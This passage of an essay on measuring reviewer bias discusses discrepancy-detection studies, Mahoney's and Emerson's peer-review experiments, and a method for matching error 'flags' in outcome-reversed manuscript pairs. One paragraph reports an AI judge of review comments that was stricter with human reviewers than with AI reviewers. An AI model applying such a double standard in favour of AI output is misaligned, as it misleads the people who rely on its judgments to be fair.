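In their other study, Cole and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of one published article on stem cells for heart failure. The article contained 39 discrepancies, two of which the team learned about only from the participants. Participants made 474 of 10,140 possible detections (4.7%), an average of fewer than two each, and 161 people (62%) found none.

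Half of the participants were medical students, but the median among the others was also zero. Many participants did not follow the instructions. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables, while others looked for possible conclusions in the results or compared the groups. A single article is not enough to establish a general detection rate, but readers who weren't told to look for errors would probably do worse.

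Eighteen percent of the participants reported the most commonly noticed discrepancy, a large difference in heart function between the groups before treatment. None noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a four-step scale of heart-failure symptoms.

### Uneven use of checks

About half of the psychology articles that statcheck could read contained an inconsistent p-value, so someone who checks ten articles she dislikes can expect to find an error in about five. If she never checks the articles she likes, her list of errors, all of which may be real, will seem to show that her opponents are careless.

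Mahoney's 1977 experiment is the best-known evidence that reviewers also judge a study more harshly when its results are unwelcome. He reversed the result by swapping the curves of children who received prizes for solving puzzles and children who merely had access to the puzzles. When the results were unwelcome, reviewers rated the methods lower. They also gave the presentation of the data 2.6 out of 6 instead of 4.3, and the scientific contribution 2.4 instead of 4.3.

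Reviewers also mentioned the accidental mistake in the number of children more often after unwelcome results (10 of 14) than after welcome ones (3 of 12). Fisher's exact test gives p = .047 for these counts, which agrees with Mahoney's p < .05.

His other three groups make the result less clear. Fourteen reviewers saw no results, and five of them mentioned the mistake. That rate lies between the other two, but these reviewers had only the methods section to check, without the table that showed twelve children. The other two groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted in favour of the behaviourist view for one group and against it for the other. The pattern reversed in these groups, where 7 of 13 reviewers mentioned the mistake when the discussion was welcome and 4 of 14 when it was not (p = .25). Across all four groups that saw results, 10 of 25 reviewers mentioned the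 mistake when the message was welcome and 14 of 28 when it was unwelcome, which is little difference.

Reviewers may have reacted to the data and ignored the discussion, which also had no clear effect on their ratings. But Mahoney had not planned to study the mistake, and with 12 to 14 reviewers per group, chance could explain much of the pattern.

Emerson's later and larger trial tested the same idea deliberately. According to Science News, the team planted five subtle errors in each version of the manuscript. Reviewers found few of them in either version, with an average of 0.85 in the one that reported no difference and 0.41 in the positive one (p < .001), but they were twice as likely to catch a given error when the treatment had not worked. The typical bias may be smaller, though. Discover reports that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects than a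 more recent field experiment on peer review.

AI systems can apply uneven standards too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI judge of review comments that was sometimes stricter with people than with other AI systems. A human reviewer complained that a paper's text did not refer to several figures. The AI judge rejected the complaint because the text cited all six main figures, but two experts accepted it because the paper never properly discussed the figures. The judge was too lenient with an AI reviewer's claim that something in another paper was mathematically impossible. These mistakes were selected, so they do not show how common the double standard is.

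### Equal flags in paired copies

An experimenter who compares criticism of two outcome-reversed copies has to separate the reader's standards from the copies' errors. Let F be the number of flags in a copy and d the probability that the reader notices and reports each one. The reader then makes F × d justified complaints on average, and the difference between the copies is

F₁d₁ − F₂d₂.

If both copies have the same number of flags, this becomes F × (d₁ − d₂), which differs from zero only if the reader treats the copies differently. If the numbers differ, the result can suggest bias where there is none or hide bias that exists. Suppose the first copy has two flags and the second has one. A fair reader who reports half of all flags will average one complaint about the first copy and half a complaint about the second. A biased reader who reports a quarter of the flags in the first copy and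 half of those in the second will average half a complaint about each, and so will seem fair.

Paired copies should have the same flags in the same places. An equal number of flags is not enough, because some are easier to notice than others. In the stem-cell article, detection rates ranged from 18% to zero. The experimenter should run the same checks with the same settings on both copies before anyone reviews them, so that she can still repair a flag that appears in only one. She should then compare readers' criticism of the two copies only where the flags match.

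False alarms matter too, because they can prompt criticism. An odds ratio of 20.00 (5.00 to 80.00) passes the ratio check, but its correct reversal, 0.05 (0.01 to 0.20), fails if the reader ignores rounding. Printing more decimals in both versions of the result solves the problem.

*Justice in Judgment* (2025), an audit of AI reviewers, satisfies the rule by design. It varies only the authors' institution or gender and keeps each paper's content fixed, so the numbers cannot differ. The content cannot be kept fixed when the finding itself has to change. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same data and reached different conclusions, and the quality of their analyses was compared afterwards. An AI review passed 137 of the 160 analyses, and the pass rates of the opposing personas did not differ significantly on any of the four questions.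 This makes a difference in quality a less likely explanation for the different conclusions, but analyses with similar pass rates can still have different flaws.

The rule requires both copies to have the same flags, so an experimenter can keep an error if it appears in both, as Emerson's team did deliberately and Mahoney did by accident. Real papers contain errors, so readers may treat a flawless pair differently from the papers they normally see. An experimenter also cannot use a flawless pair to test whether readers search harder for errors in unwelcome results, because there are none to find.

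The error must also mean the same thing in both copies. If the treated group's mean is 0.10 too high, it exaggerates a benefit in one copy and understates a harm in the other, so a reader could reasonably object to one more than the other. A wrong number of participants avoids this problem. Not every pair needs an error. In Cole and colleagues' comparison, 26 of the 50 unretracted trials had no discrepancy, so a mix of clean and flawed pairs would be closer to the published literature than a set of only one kind.
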